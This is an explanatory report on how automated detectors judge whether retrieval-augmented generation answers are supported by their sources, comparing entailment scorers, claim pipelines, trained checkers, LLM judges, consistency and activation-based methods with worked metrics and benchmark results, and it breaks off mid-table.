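# Automated hallucination detection for retrieval-augmented generation: how reliable it is and when people should review the answers

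## What counts as a hallucination when the answer rests on retrieved sources?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents retrieved for a question before answering it. This lets a company or hospital build a chatbot that answers questions from its own manuals or guidelines without retraining the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge that its training did not cover.

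Models still make things up when given the right document. This is usually called "hallucination", though Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* that researchers have not agreed on one definition, partly because the meaning varies with the task and the type of error. The problem is easier to handle in RAG than elsewhere because the retrieved text is on record and anyone can compare the answer with it. A *detector* is any automatic method that makes this comparison and labels an answer, or a single claim in it, as supported or unsupported. Some detectors are small models built for the purpose, and others are large language models prompted to act as judges.

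Suppose the leaflet for a fictional drug reads, "5 mg daily for adults; 2.5 mg in kidney disease". A user asks about the dose, and the system retrieves the leaflet and answers, "Adults take 5 mg daily, including adults with kidney disease." The standard adult dose is right, but the answer doubles the dose for patients with kidney disease, in a sentence that reads like a fair paraphrase of the leaflet.

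### From documents to a cited answer

A RAG system works in four steps: index, retrieve, generate and cite. During indexing, before anyone asks a question, software extracts clean text from the documents and cuts it into chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system also stores each chunk's source, page number and timestamp, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says allows filtering and citation later. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a keyword index alongside the vectors, because exact matching is better at finding identifiers and numbers. Tang and colleagues warn that fixed-length chunks can break a text off mid-thought. A cut at the leaflet's semicolon, for example, would put the adult dose in one chunk and the kidney dose in another.

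When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and looks for the nearest chunks. Lewis and colleagues gave each chunk *z* a probability for question *x* according to

p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x)),

where d(z) is the chunk's vector and q(x) the question's. The larger the product, the higher the chunk ranks. Their index held 21 million chunks of Wikipedia, 100 words each, and in training they kept the top five or ten per question. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call retrieval the primary decision-making component of a RAG system, since it selects the parts of the collection that the model gets to use. The text that ends up in front of the model is the *context*.

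The third step, generation, is usually just a long prompt. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) prints its prompt in full. The prompt contains ten retrieved passages, the question, and instructions for the model (GPT-4o-mini) to rely on the passages alone and to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" where they fall short. These instructions don't remove what the model learned in training, and nothing in the mechanism keeps that knowledge separate from the passages.

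The same prompt asks the model to cite a passage number after each claim. The model generates these numbers the same way it generates the rest of its text. Tang and colleagues point out that a citation may therefore merely attach a source to something the model had already learned in training.

Newer "agentic" systems let the model decide whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The steps are the same, but the context may build up over several searches.

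### Faithfulness and correctness

An answer is *faithful* if the context supports everything in it, even if the answer is false. It is *correct* if it is true and answers the question, whatever the context contains. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for businesses, scores the two separately. It notes that a reply that properly admits missing evidence can be faithful and still fail on correctness, because the question did have an answer.

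Let the question be "What is the daily dose in kidney disease?" All four combinations can then occur.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Answer: 2.5 mg. The leaflet gives 2.5 mg, and that is the right dose. | Answer: 2.5 mg. The leaflet gives 2.5 mg but is out of date; the manufacturer has since cut the dose to 1 mg. |
| **Unfaithful** | Answer: 2.5 mg. The retrieved chunk holds only the adult dose; the model had the right figure from training. | Answer: 5 mg. The leaflet gives 2.5 mg, and that is the right dose. |

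Three of the four cells contain the same answer, so nobody could tell those three apart by reading the answer alone or judging how confident it sounds.

Both mixed cells occur in practice. For the faithful but false cell, *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) took questions that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 had answered correctly without documents and supplied only false context. GPT-4o no longer gave the right answer in 56.8% of cases, and Llama 3.1 in 56.3%. This measure counts lost right answers, which are not quite the same as false statements copied from the documents, but it shows how often false context can override what a model would otherwise have got right.

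Evidence of unfaithful but true answers goes back to the first RAG system. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues found that the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the right answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the documents rather than purely from recall of training data.

Even a true answer is a problem if the retrieved source does not support it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives an example in which the context is a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*, and the answer credits him with *Romeo and Juliet*. The user cannot verify this from the source, and the same reliance on training will produce a false answer whenever the training was wrong. The risk is small with Shakespeare, but a correct drug dose is much less reassuring when nobody can check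 the basis for it.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

An *intrinsic* error contradicts the context, as when the leaflet gives 2.5 mg for kidney disease and the answer gives 5 mg. An *extrinsic* error adds something that the context does not mention, such as "take it with food". *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark, TRIVIA+, on this distinction. Annotators gave each sentence of an answer one of four labels: Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned, or Supplementary (for remarks that do not bear on the question). The strictest label on any sentence determined the label of the whole answer, so a single wrong sentence was enough to make an answer unsupported.

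The annotators' guidelines are also strict about outside knowledge. In one worked example, an answer describes Pete Docter as the chief creative officer of Pixar, while the article mentions only "Docter". The prescribed label is Not Mentioned, even though the job title is correct.

An answer that contradicts its source can also be true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a case where the context dates Google's founding to 2001 and the answer gives 1998. The answer is correct, but it is still an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the context. The same would apply to a model that correctly answered "1 mg" when an outdated leaflet gave a different figure.

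The research literature does not use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" consistently. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), an early source for the pair, counts an error as intrinsic when it misuses material from the document, even if the document merely fails to confirm the result. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", but the article mentioned both Khan and the mayoralty without connecting them in that way. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with the model's *training data*. By that definition, a model that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics because its training ended before Paris has not hallucinated. Bang, Ji and colleagues chose this definition because judging truth requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define or even controversial,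 whereas judging consistency with the input and the training data does not. But someone checking a RAG answer has the context and usually no access to the training data, so this report uses "extrinsic" in the narrower sense of "not mentioned in the context".

Maynez and colleagues thought that a true extrinsic addition should not count as an error, at least in summaries, where background knowledge can improve the text. In their study, trained annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Even the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists contained unsupported material in 76.9% of cases, most of it presumably true, so a strict faithfulness test would fail about three quarters of them. In the machine-written summaries, however, annotators who could consult Wikipedia and Google Search found over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations to be erroneous. Those models date from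 2020 or earlier, and the rate surely does not carry over to current ones. Still, it suggests that unsupported material deserves suspicion even though some of it is true, because the reader can't tell which part.

The choice also changes what a score means. Two open-source evaluation toolkits offer a metric called "faithfulness", and each divides the number of acceptable claims by the number of all claims. Ragas' *Faithfulness* accepts a claim if one can infer it from the context. DeepEval's *Faithfulness* accepts a claim, by default, if it does not contradict the context. Give both the answer "Adults take 5 mg daily, with food", and by these definitions the score is 0.5 in Ragas and 1.0 in DeepEval. (DeepEval's documentation also tells users that a truth absent from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful, which is hard to square with that default. An option to stop counting ambiguous claims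 as faithful exists, switched off.)

Bal and Puhan had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions without any documents. DeepEval's metric gave these answers 0.978 for faithfulness, well above the 0.893 to 0.902 that the same model scored with retrieval, because an empty context contains nothing for an answer to contradict. Bal and Puhan rightly call the result an artefact, but anyone comparing the systems on that score alone would have ranked the one without sources first.

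### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector can flag a supported item or miss an unsupported one, and the two errors are rarely equally harmful. In measuring these errors, "positive" here always means an *unsupported* item, since that is what the detector is meant to find.

The table below covers 100 hypothetical answers, 35 of them unsupported. Its rounded figures approximate the results of an LLM judge that Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+, where 1,123 of 3,224 answers were unfaithful.

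| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsupported** | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| **Supported** | 19 | 46 | 65 |
| **Total** | 48 | 52 | 100 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | What it is | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | share of unsupported items that the detector passes | 6/35 = 17% |
| Recall | share of unsupported items that the detector flags | 29/35 = 83% |
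| False-alarm rate | share of supported items that the detector flags | 19/65 = 29% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that really are unsupported | 29/48 = 60% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the accuracy on unsupported and on supported items | (83% + 71%)/2 = 77% |

Some publications treat supported answers as the positive class instead. The same detector then has a precision of 88% (46/52) on the same 100 answers, although it has not improved. Comparing results across publications requires checking which class each one treats as positive.

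Precision also depends heavily on how common unsupported answers are. Chen and colleagues deliberately raised their share by choosing questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so the 35% in their benchmark doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use. Suppose only 50 answers in 1,000 were unsupported, with the miss rate and false-alarm rate unchanged. The detector would flag about 41 of the 50, along with about 278 sound answers. Precision would fall from 60% to 13%, meaning about seven of every eight flagged answers would be false alarms.

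Plain accuracy misleads in the opposite way. On those 1,000 answers, a detector that passed everything would be 95% accurate without catching any errors. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss, which is why balanced accuracy is preferable when errors are rare.

### What reaches the detector

Chen and colleagues gave their judge model an article, a question and an answer, and instructed it to verify the answer using only the article. DeepEval similarly requires a question, an answer and the retrieved context. An LLM judge also has knowledge from its training, but it is instructed not to use it.

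A detector given only the question, the context and the answer can catch "5 mg" where the leaflet gives "2.5 mg", but even a better one could not tell the two faithful cells of the dosing table apart, because all three inputs are identical in both. The cells differ only in the manufacturer's change to the dose, which does not appear in any of the inputs.

The detector also can't check an answer against text that the retriever did not return. If the leaflet was split at the semicolon and the retriever returned only the first chunk, the context fully supports the answer "5 mg daily for adults". Even a perfect detector would pass it, and a patient with kidney disease would have no sign that the leaflet had a second half.

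## How do automatic detectors decide whether a source supports an answer?

Most detectors compare the answer with the context piece by piece. They differ in how they split the two texts, which model they use to compare the pieces, and how they combine the results into a verdict. Consistency methods instead compare the answer with other answers from the model that wrote it, and activation-based methods measure that model's internal activations as it writes.

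The leaflet answer can be run through all of them. Suppose the retriever has returned the whole leaflet, "5 mg daily for adults; 2.5 mg in kidney disease", and the answer is again "Adults take 5 mg daily, including adults with kidney disease." Everything needed to catch the error is in the context. (The detector scores given for this example are invented.)

### Entailment scorers

Natural language inference (NLI) models estimate whether one text *entails* another, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is. Given two sentences, an NLI model returns separate probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Early attempts to use these models to check summaries against their sources did barely better than guessing, even though the models already did well on sentence pairs.

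Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the failure to length. The models had learned from single sentences, and researchers were feeding them whole documents. In one example, an NLI model gave a three-sentence summary a 0.91 probability of entailment although nothing in the source supported the third sentence. SummaC instead splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. For the same example, the entailment scores are:

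| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest score** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest score in each column, since one supporting sentence is enough, and averages the results, which gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67. The third sentence's low score is obvious in the bottom row but much less so in the average. If a ten-sentence answer had nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04, the average would be 0.89, and the answer would pass most thresholds.

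Taking the lowest score instead of the average would catch that sentence. But on six summarization datasets, Laban and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 72.1% with the average and 68.8% with the lowest score. This is probably because NLI models sometimes give a supported sentence a low score, and when only the lowest score counts, one such error gives the whole answer a low score. A second version of SummaC reduces the effect of single extreme scores by feeding the full spread of scores in each column to a small trained layer, which raised balanced accuracy to 74.4%.

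Taking the highest score over the source sentences causes a different problem for the leaflet answer. Suppose the leaflet gave its two doses in separate sentences. The first, "5 mg daily for adults", read alone, supports 5 mg for adults with kidney disease, because they are adults. An NLI model might reasonably score the answer at 0.8 against the first sentence and 0.02 against the second. The highest score is 0.8, so the answer passes even though the second sentence contradicts it.

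Larger pieces of the source would help here. Laban and colleagues found that blocks of two source sentences did slightly better than single sentences in all four comparisons. Adding the contradiction score should also help with the leaflet, but in their tests it slightly improved results with two NLI models and slightly worsened them with the best one.

### Claim pipelines

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found 4.4 separate facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. It therefore splits each text into *atomic claims*, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks them one at a time. An answer's score is again the share of its claims that are supported, and a model's overall FActScore is the average over all its answers, excluding refusals.

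*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to RAG with two prompts. The first asks a language model to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. The second presents the retrieved context with the list of statements and asks for a short explanation and a yes or no on whether the context supports each one. Min and colleagues instead looked up Wikipedia passages to check each claim.

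The leaflet answer contains two claims:

- Adults take 5 mg daily. (supported)
- Adults with kidney disease take 5 mg daily. (unsupported)

The score is 1/2 = 0.5, but it depends on how finely the model splits the text. If the model splits the first claim into "Adults take the drug daily" and "The adult dose is 5 mg", the score rises to 2/3. Adding three correct claims to the original two would raise the score to 4/5, even though the answer would still contain the wrong dose.

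The ratio gives every claim equal weight, which Min and colleagues list as an assumption. They also assume that whether the source supports a claim is indisputable, and that the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies come reasonably close to meeting these last two assumptions, but a company's folder of old and new manuals may not. The score also doesn't account for omissions, so an answer that says less can score higher. For deciding whether to release an individual answer, holding it back if any claim is unsupported is better than setting a threshold on the ratio.

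Splitting an answer into separate claims can also lose the error. A model might produce "Adults take 5 mg daily" and "Some adults have kidney disease", and a lenient checker would pass both.

FActScore was built to rate models, which is easier than judging single answers. Its best automated variants came within two percentage points of the human score for a model. But Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller Llama-based checker, while the Llama-based checker often estimated the overall score better. ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly unsupported facts that it passed, whereas the other checker's mistakes tended to cancel out. Mistakes that cancel out make a ranking of models more accurate, but users can still receive answers that were wrongly passed.

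Some methods check even smaller units, such as the entities named in an answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, match these entities with the retrieved evidence, then change the evidence to see whether the match is stable. Looking only for the entities would not be enough for the leaflet, because it contains both "5 mg" and "kidney disease", and an answer could mention both and still be wrong.

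### Trained checkers

Checking every claim with a large model gets expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that a biography of 110 to 150 words in the FActScore data needs 130 to 205 checks, because each fact is compared with five documents. MiniCheck replaces the large model with a small one trained only for this task. Its best version has 770 million parameters and, according to the paper, costs one four-hundredth as much as GPT-4.

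A model that checks claims against sources needs many examples of subtle errors to learn from. People are slow to label these, so the MiniCheck team had GPT-4 construct them. For each fact in a human-written claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination. It then wrote a document containing all these sentences, and further versions that each left one out. Leaving out a sentence usually means the document no longer supports the claim, even though the text looks almost the same, so a model trained on these examples cannot rely on matching words alone. The team also made examples from real documents by deleting sentences and relabeling the result. The two methods produced 14,000 synthetic examples, to which the team added 21,000 from ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult NLI problems.

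MiniCheck takes a document and a sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as supported. It doesn't need a separate step to split the sentence into claims. If the input is the whole leaflet, it includes both doses, and MiniCheck has a fair chance of catching the error. With several documents, however, MiniCheck accepts a sentence if any one of them supports it. If the system had split the leaflet into two chunks and checked them separately, MiniCheck could accept the answer based on the first chunk alone, as in SummaC. Joining the chunks before the check avoids this.

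The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the company Vectara, also returns a single score, meant as the probability that the response is consistent with the context. Vectara trained it on correct and hallucinated responses from various language models. In an example from *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025), the response "I am in California" scores 0.3 when the context is "I am in the United States". The response could be true, but the context does not establish it. HHEM would likewise give the leaflet answer one number, without indicating which part is wrong.

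Patronus AI's Lynx is a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on annotated answers, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters. It takes the question, the document and the answer, writes out its reasoning and ends with PASS or FAIL. Its prompt forbids answers from contradicting the document or adding new information to it, so Lynx covers both intrinsic and extrinsic errors. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes a similar detector, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, which has 8 billion parameters and returns yes or no, with optional reasoning.

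LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) is a model trained to find the unsupported parts of an answer. It processes the context, question and answer together and gives each answer token (a word or part of one) a probability of being unsupported. It then merges neighboring tokens above 0.5 into a span. On the leaflet answer, it would ideally highlight only "including adults with kidney disease", which would show a reviewer where to look.

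LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, a set of 18,000 model-written texts in which people had marked the unsupported passages. Its two versions have 150 million and 396 million parameters and process 30 to 60 examples per second on one graphics processor. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports that the tool now supports seven languages. It adds Danish and Icelandic by training on answers into which a language model had inserted errors.

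*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) presents a detector that explains its verdict. The team built it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two stages. First, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, wrote reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for examples from public datasets. The team discarded an example if its verdict was wrong, if its explanation did not make the model being trained more likely to predict the correct label, or if it helped with too narrow a range of cases. This cut the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000.

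The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model received one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format and one for a useful explanation. An explanation counted as useful if an untrained Llama model reached the correct verdict after reading it. For the leaflet, FaithLens might explain that the source gives 2.5 mg, not 5 mg, for kidney disease, which a person can check in seconds. However, the reward favors explanations that lead to the right label, and these may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

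These results also cast doubt on the value of claim-splitting. When Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims first, FaithLens's average score rose only from 86.4 to 86.6, and the other checkers they tested gained little or nothing. Splitting still shows which claim failed, but it apparently adds little accuracy when the checker was trained on sentences with several facts.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. The prompt supplies the context, the question, the answer and the criterion, and the meaning of the verdict depends on that criterion. In *LatentAudit*, Yu, Xing and Han (2026) used GPT-4o as one of their baselines, asking it whether the evidence fully supported the answer and allowing only "SUPPORTED" or "UNSUPPORTED" as a reply. Sardana prompts the judge to rate from 1 to 5 how confident it is that the answer is "good and accurate". This is closer to a test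 of correctness, since a judge could give the top rating to an answer with the right dose even if the context did not contain that dose.

A competent judge given the yes-or-no prompt should mark the leaflet answer as unsupported. On Sardana's scale, a 4 means the information is accurate and covers most of the question, and a judge might choose it because the standard dose is right. Someone then has to decide whether a 4 is high enough to release the answer.

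Prometheus 2, a language model fine-tuned to grade other models' answers, requires a rubric that describes what each rating means. Sardana's rubric for biomedical questions gives 3 out of 5 to answers with "reasonable but unsupported elaborations", so a threshold of 3 would let some extrinsic errors through by design.

Broad numeric ratings can also be too coarse to distinguish between answers. Es and colleagues gave ChatGPT pairs of answers, one written with the source and one without. Its ratings from 0 to 10 agreed with human annotators about which answer was more faithful in 72% of pairs, while the Ragas claim pipeline agreed in 95%. Ties lowered the ratings' accuracy because the researchers broke them at random. The test covered only 50 Wikipedia pages and used a 2023 model, so current judges may well not show such a gap.

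A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer in different runs. Running it five times and getting four "unsupported" verdicts gives a score of 0.8 instead of a single yes or no. Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model combines the model's assessment of the answer with token probabilities and agreement among repeatedly sampled answers. Repetition reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a judge that misreads the leaflet the same way every time.

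### Consistency methods

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a way to look for hallucinations without a source. It has the model answer the same question several times and measures how well the other answers agree with the first. According to Es and colleagues, the idea is that factual answers tend to stay the same between samples, and invented ones tend to vary. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists three ways to measure agreement: similarity of meaning, overlap of word sequences, and quiz questions answered from each sample. A fourth variant, which prompts a language model to compare the samples, worked best in the original tests but needs a lot of computation.

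*Semantic entropy* measures the spread of meanings directly. It sorts the samples into groups that mean the same thing and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. Suppose a user asks for the dose in kidney disease and the system answers ten times. If five answers give 5 mg and five give 2.5 mg, H is 1. If nine give 5 mg and one gives 2.5 mg, it is 0.47. If all ten give 5 mg, it is 0, the most reassuring score possible, and all ten are wrong.

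Disagreement between samples reflects the model's uncertainty, given its training and the prompt. Neither method compares the answer with the leaflet. Every sample comes from the same model and the same context, so all of them can repeat a falsehood learned in training or misread the same kind of sentence. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of model safety, found that leading models scored high on a SelfCheckGPT test but did not do equally well on tests of factual accuracy, and it warns that self-consistency does not ensure truth. These methods can also flag correct answers, because a model may mention different true details each time.

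These methods are therefore best suited to questions without a source. When a source is available, comparing the answer with it is more direct and usually takes less computation. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy each require 5 to 20 generations per question.

### Methods that read the model's activations

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it generates text. Several detectors check these numbers for signs that the model is relying on its training rather than the context.

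*ReDeEP* (2024) focuses on two components. Some attention heads copy information from the context, and feed-forward layers hold much of what the model learned in training. ReDeEP links RAG hallucinations to copying heads that contribute too little and feed-forward layers that contribute too much. For each token t, it computes

H(t) = α · P(t) − β · E(t),

where P(t) measures the contribution of stored knowledge, summed over selected feed-forward layers, and E(t) measures the use of the context, summed over the copying heads. The weights α and β are positive and come from a regression. The score for the answer is the average over its tokens, and a high score suggests a hallucination. A later variant, *SEReDeEP* (2025), brings in semantic entropy.

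ReDeEP's score for the leaflet answer would depend on where the error came from. If the model recalled "5 mg" from training, P would be high and E low, and the score would rise. If it copied "5 mg" from the leaflet but attached it to the wrong patients, E could be high and the answer might pass, because ReDeEP is designed to detect when a model neglects the context, not when it misreads it.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, a detector that uses labeled data to select which of a model's internal signals to use. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. RAGLens records each feature's highest value anywhere in the answer, keeps the features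 most informative about human hallucination labels, and adds up their contributions. Because the total is a sum, a user can trace a warning back to particular features and words. RAGLens needs labeled examples and a sparse autoencoder for the open model whose activations it reads. It can also check text from another model, including a closed one, by running that text through the open model.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, trace each part of the answer back to the text that influenced it. Their method works backwards through the network to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to each new one, then combines these estimates into a graph that links fragments of the answer to fragments of the context and to earlier parts of the answer. They observed that hallucinated fragments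 depended more on what the model had just written and less on the context. A small trained classifier uses each fragment and its main influences to label the fragment as hallucinated or not. The operator chooses what share of hallucinated fragments an answer may contain before it is flagged. If that share is set to zero, one hallucinated fragment is enough to flag the answer.

For the leaflet answer, the graph might link "including adults with kidney disease" to both doses. The classifier would then process the relevant text together and could flag the conflict, so this method might catch a copying mistake that ReDeEP would miss.

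LatentAudit is the simplest of these methods to run. It averages the activations of the most distinctive words in the answer into a vector a, and converts the context into a vector d of the same length. It then computes

D = √((a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d)),

where the matrix Σ describes how such differences normally vary. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives extra weight to deviations in directions where there is usually little variation. An answer too far from its context gets flagged. Yu and colleagues needed 200 labeled examples to set the threshold and fit the conversion, and the check itself took 0.77 milliseconds.

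Yu and colleagues' results call for caution because they created the hallucinated half of their main test set by replacing the retrieved context with text that contradicted it. The whole answer then conflicts with its source, whereas the leaflet answer states one dose correctly but wrongly applies it to one group of patients. Xiong and colleagues used RAGTruth, which contains errors that models made on their own.

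Yu and colleagues also built a harder test that included incomplete evidence. In one set of examples, the answer was always that a therapy reduces mortality. With evidence that it does, the distance was 3.2, below the threshold of about 5.4. With evidence that the therapy had no effect, the distance was 7.8. With evidence only that researchers had evaluated the therapy in 100 patients, the distance was 5.9, slightly above the threshold, so the answer was rejected. Yu and colleagues count this last rejection as a false alarm, which is odd because the evidence does not support the answer. The leaflet answer's wording overlaps heavily with its source, so its distance would probably also be close to the threshold.

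### Cost and access

Published costs are hard to compare. Yu and colleagues report $0.15 per query for a GPT-4o judgment, $0.45 for SelfCheckGPT and $0.0006 for LatentAudit. Si and colleagues report $7.30 for running GPT-4o on about 1,200 examples, or roughly $0.006 each, which is 1/25 of Yu and colleagues' GPT-4o figure. They report $15.30 for GPT-5.2 and $0.10 for FaithLens on the same examples. The ranking of methods by cost is more reliable than the dollar amounts, so the table gives only relative costs.

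| Family | Input | Output | Relative cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment scorers (SummaC) | Context and answer, split into sentences | Score per sentence, combined into one | Low: a small model, run on every pair | Text only |
| Claim pipelines (FActScore, Ragas) | Answer and context or other source; Ragas also uses the question | Share of supported claims, with a verdict on each | High: a language model extracts and checks the claims | Text, plus a language model |
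| Trained checkers (MiniCheck, HHEM, Lynx, LettuceDetect, FaithLens) | Context and answer or claim; some also use the question | Score, pass/fail, marked spans, or verdict with explanation | Low for the smallest; moderate for Lynx 70B | Text, plus a machine to run the checker |
| LLM judges | Context, question, answer and criterion | Yes/no or rating, often with reasons | Moderate to high; multiplied by repeated runs | Text, plus a strong language model, often from an outside provider |
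| Consistency methods (SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy) | Several answers to the same prompt | Degree of disagreement | High: 5 to 20 generations | Ability to rerun the model that answered |
| Activation-based methods (ReDeEP, RAGLens, reasoning graphs, LatentAudit) | Activations, and for reasoning graphs also gradients | Score; some also point to words or fragments | Very low for LatentAudit; higher for reasoning graphs, which trace every token | An open-weight model and labeled examples |

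## How accurate are the detectors, and how good are the labels they are scored against?

In recent tests on mistakes that language models made on their own, the better detectors reached a balanced accuracy of roughly 70% to 85%, where a coin toss gets 50%. They caught most unsupported answers but also flagged many sound ones. Some of these apparent errors are mistakes in the human labels, which are less reliable than most leaderboards imply.

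### Natural errors and planted errors

Chen and colleagues at Amazon built TRIVIA+ from five existing datasets of questions with source texts. The questions range from trivia and web searches to Covid-19 research and arithmetic over Wikipedia passages. Three language models answered them: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model from 2024 that the team could not name for legal reasons. TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers, each with its question, source text and human label. The source texts came with the questions, so the benchmark does not test retrieval.

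HaluEval, an older benchmark, uses wrong answers that GPT-3.5 wrote when instructed to answer incorrectly. This produces labeled errors with little effort, but they are much easier to detect than natural errors, which models make without being told to. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, as a detector. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, which both contain natural errors. When the team plotted the answers so that similar ones lay close together, HaluEval's wrong answers formed a separate cluster, while the natural errors were scattered among the answers without errors. The fine-tuned model had probably learned to recognize how GPT-3.5 writes when told to be wrong, which is little help in detecting natural errors.

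The table gives the F1 of five detectors. The last two columns cover only the TRIVIA+ answers with short or long contexts.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ | TRIVIA+, under 1,000 characters | TRIVIA+, over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.725 | 0.504 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.621 |
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.594 |
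| LLM judge with optimized prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.670 | 0.701 | 0.535 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 | 0.739 | 0.508 |

The judge is the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It is more than two years old, so these results are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. It still did slightly better on TRIVIA+ than the fine-tuned model, without fine-tuning. Showing it three examples it had got wrong made almost no difference, and using Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool made it worse on both sets of natural errors. The fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT had a small advantage, because the team picked the thresholds that gave them the highest F1 on the test answers.

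F1 scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because F1 depends on how common unfaithful answers are. The judge's balanced accuracy was higher on RAGTruth (82.5%) than on TRIVIA+ (76.6%), but its F1 was lower because unfaithful answers are rarer in RAGTruth. A detector that flagged every answer in TRIVIA+ would be useless, yet it would get an F1 of 0.52.

On contexts over 5,000 characters (last column), the fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT did no better than flagging every answer, assuming that unfaithful answers are about as common there as in the whole benchmark. The judge's score dropped the least, by 0.09. Part of the fine-tuned model's drop may come from its training, since the team had to leave out the longest 16% of the examples. ReDeEP, the activation-based method, could not process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because their contexts were too long.

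Ten retrieved passages of ordinary size easily add up to 5,000 characters, and the average context in TRIVIA+ is 9,300 characters. No context in the question-answering part of RAGTruth is longer than 2,800 characters, so a detector's score there does not show how it handles a long context.

### Equal scores with unequal miss rates

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, October 2026) tested a much newer judge, comparing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial checker from TypeSafe. Jev takes a claim and the evidence and returns only a label, "supported" or "not supported", with a probability. Both authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells RAG chatbots and so has an interest in cheap checking.

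GPT-6 Astra and Jev judged the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people had labeled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 73.8% and Jev 73.3%. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, 187 times as much as Jev, which cost about 5 cents.

The miss rates tell them apart. (The false-alarm counts below follow from the published accuracies and miss rates.)

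| | GPT-6 Astra | Jev |
|---|---|---|
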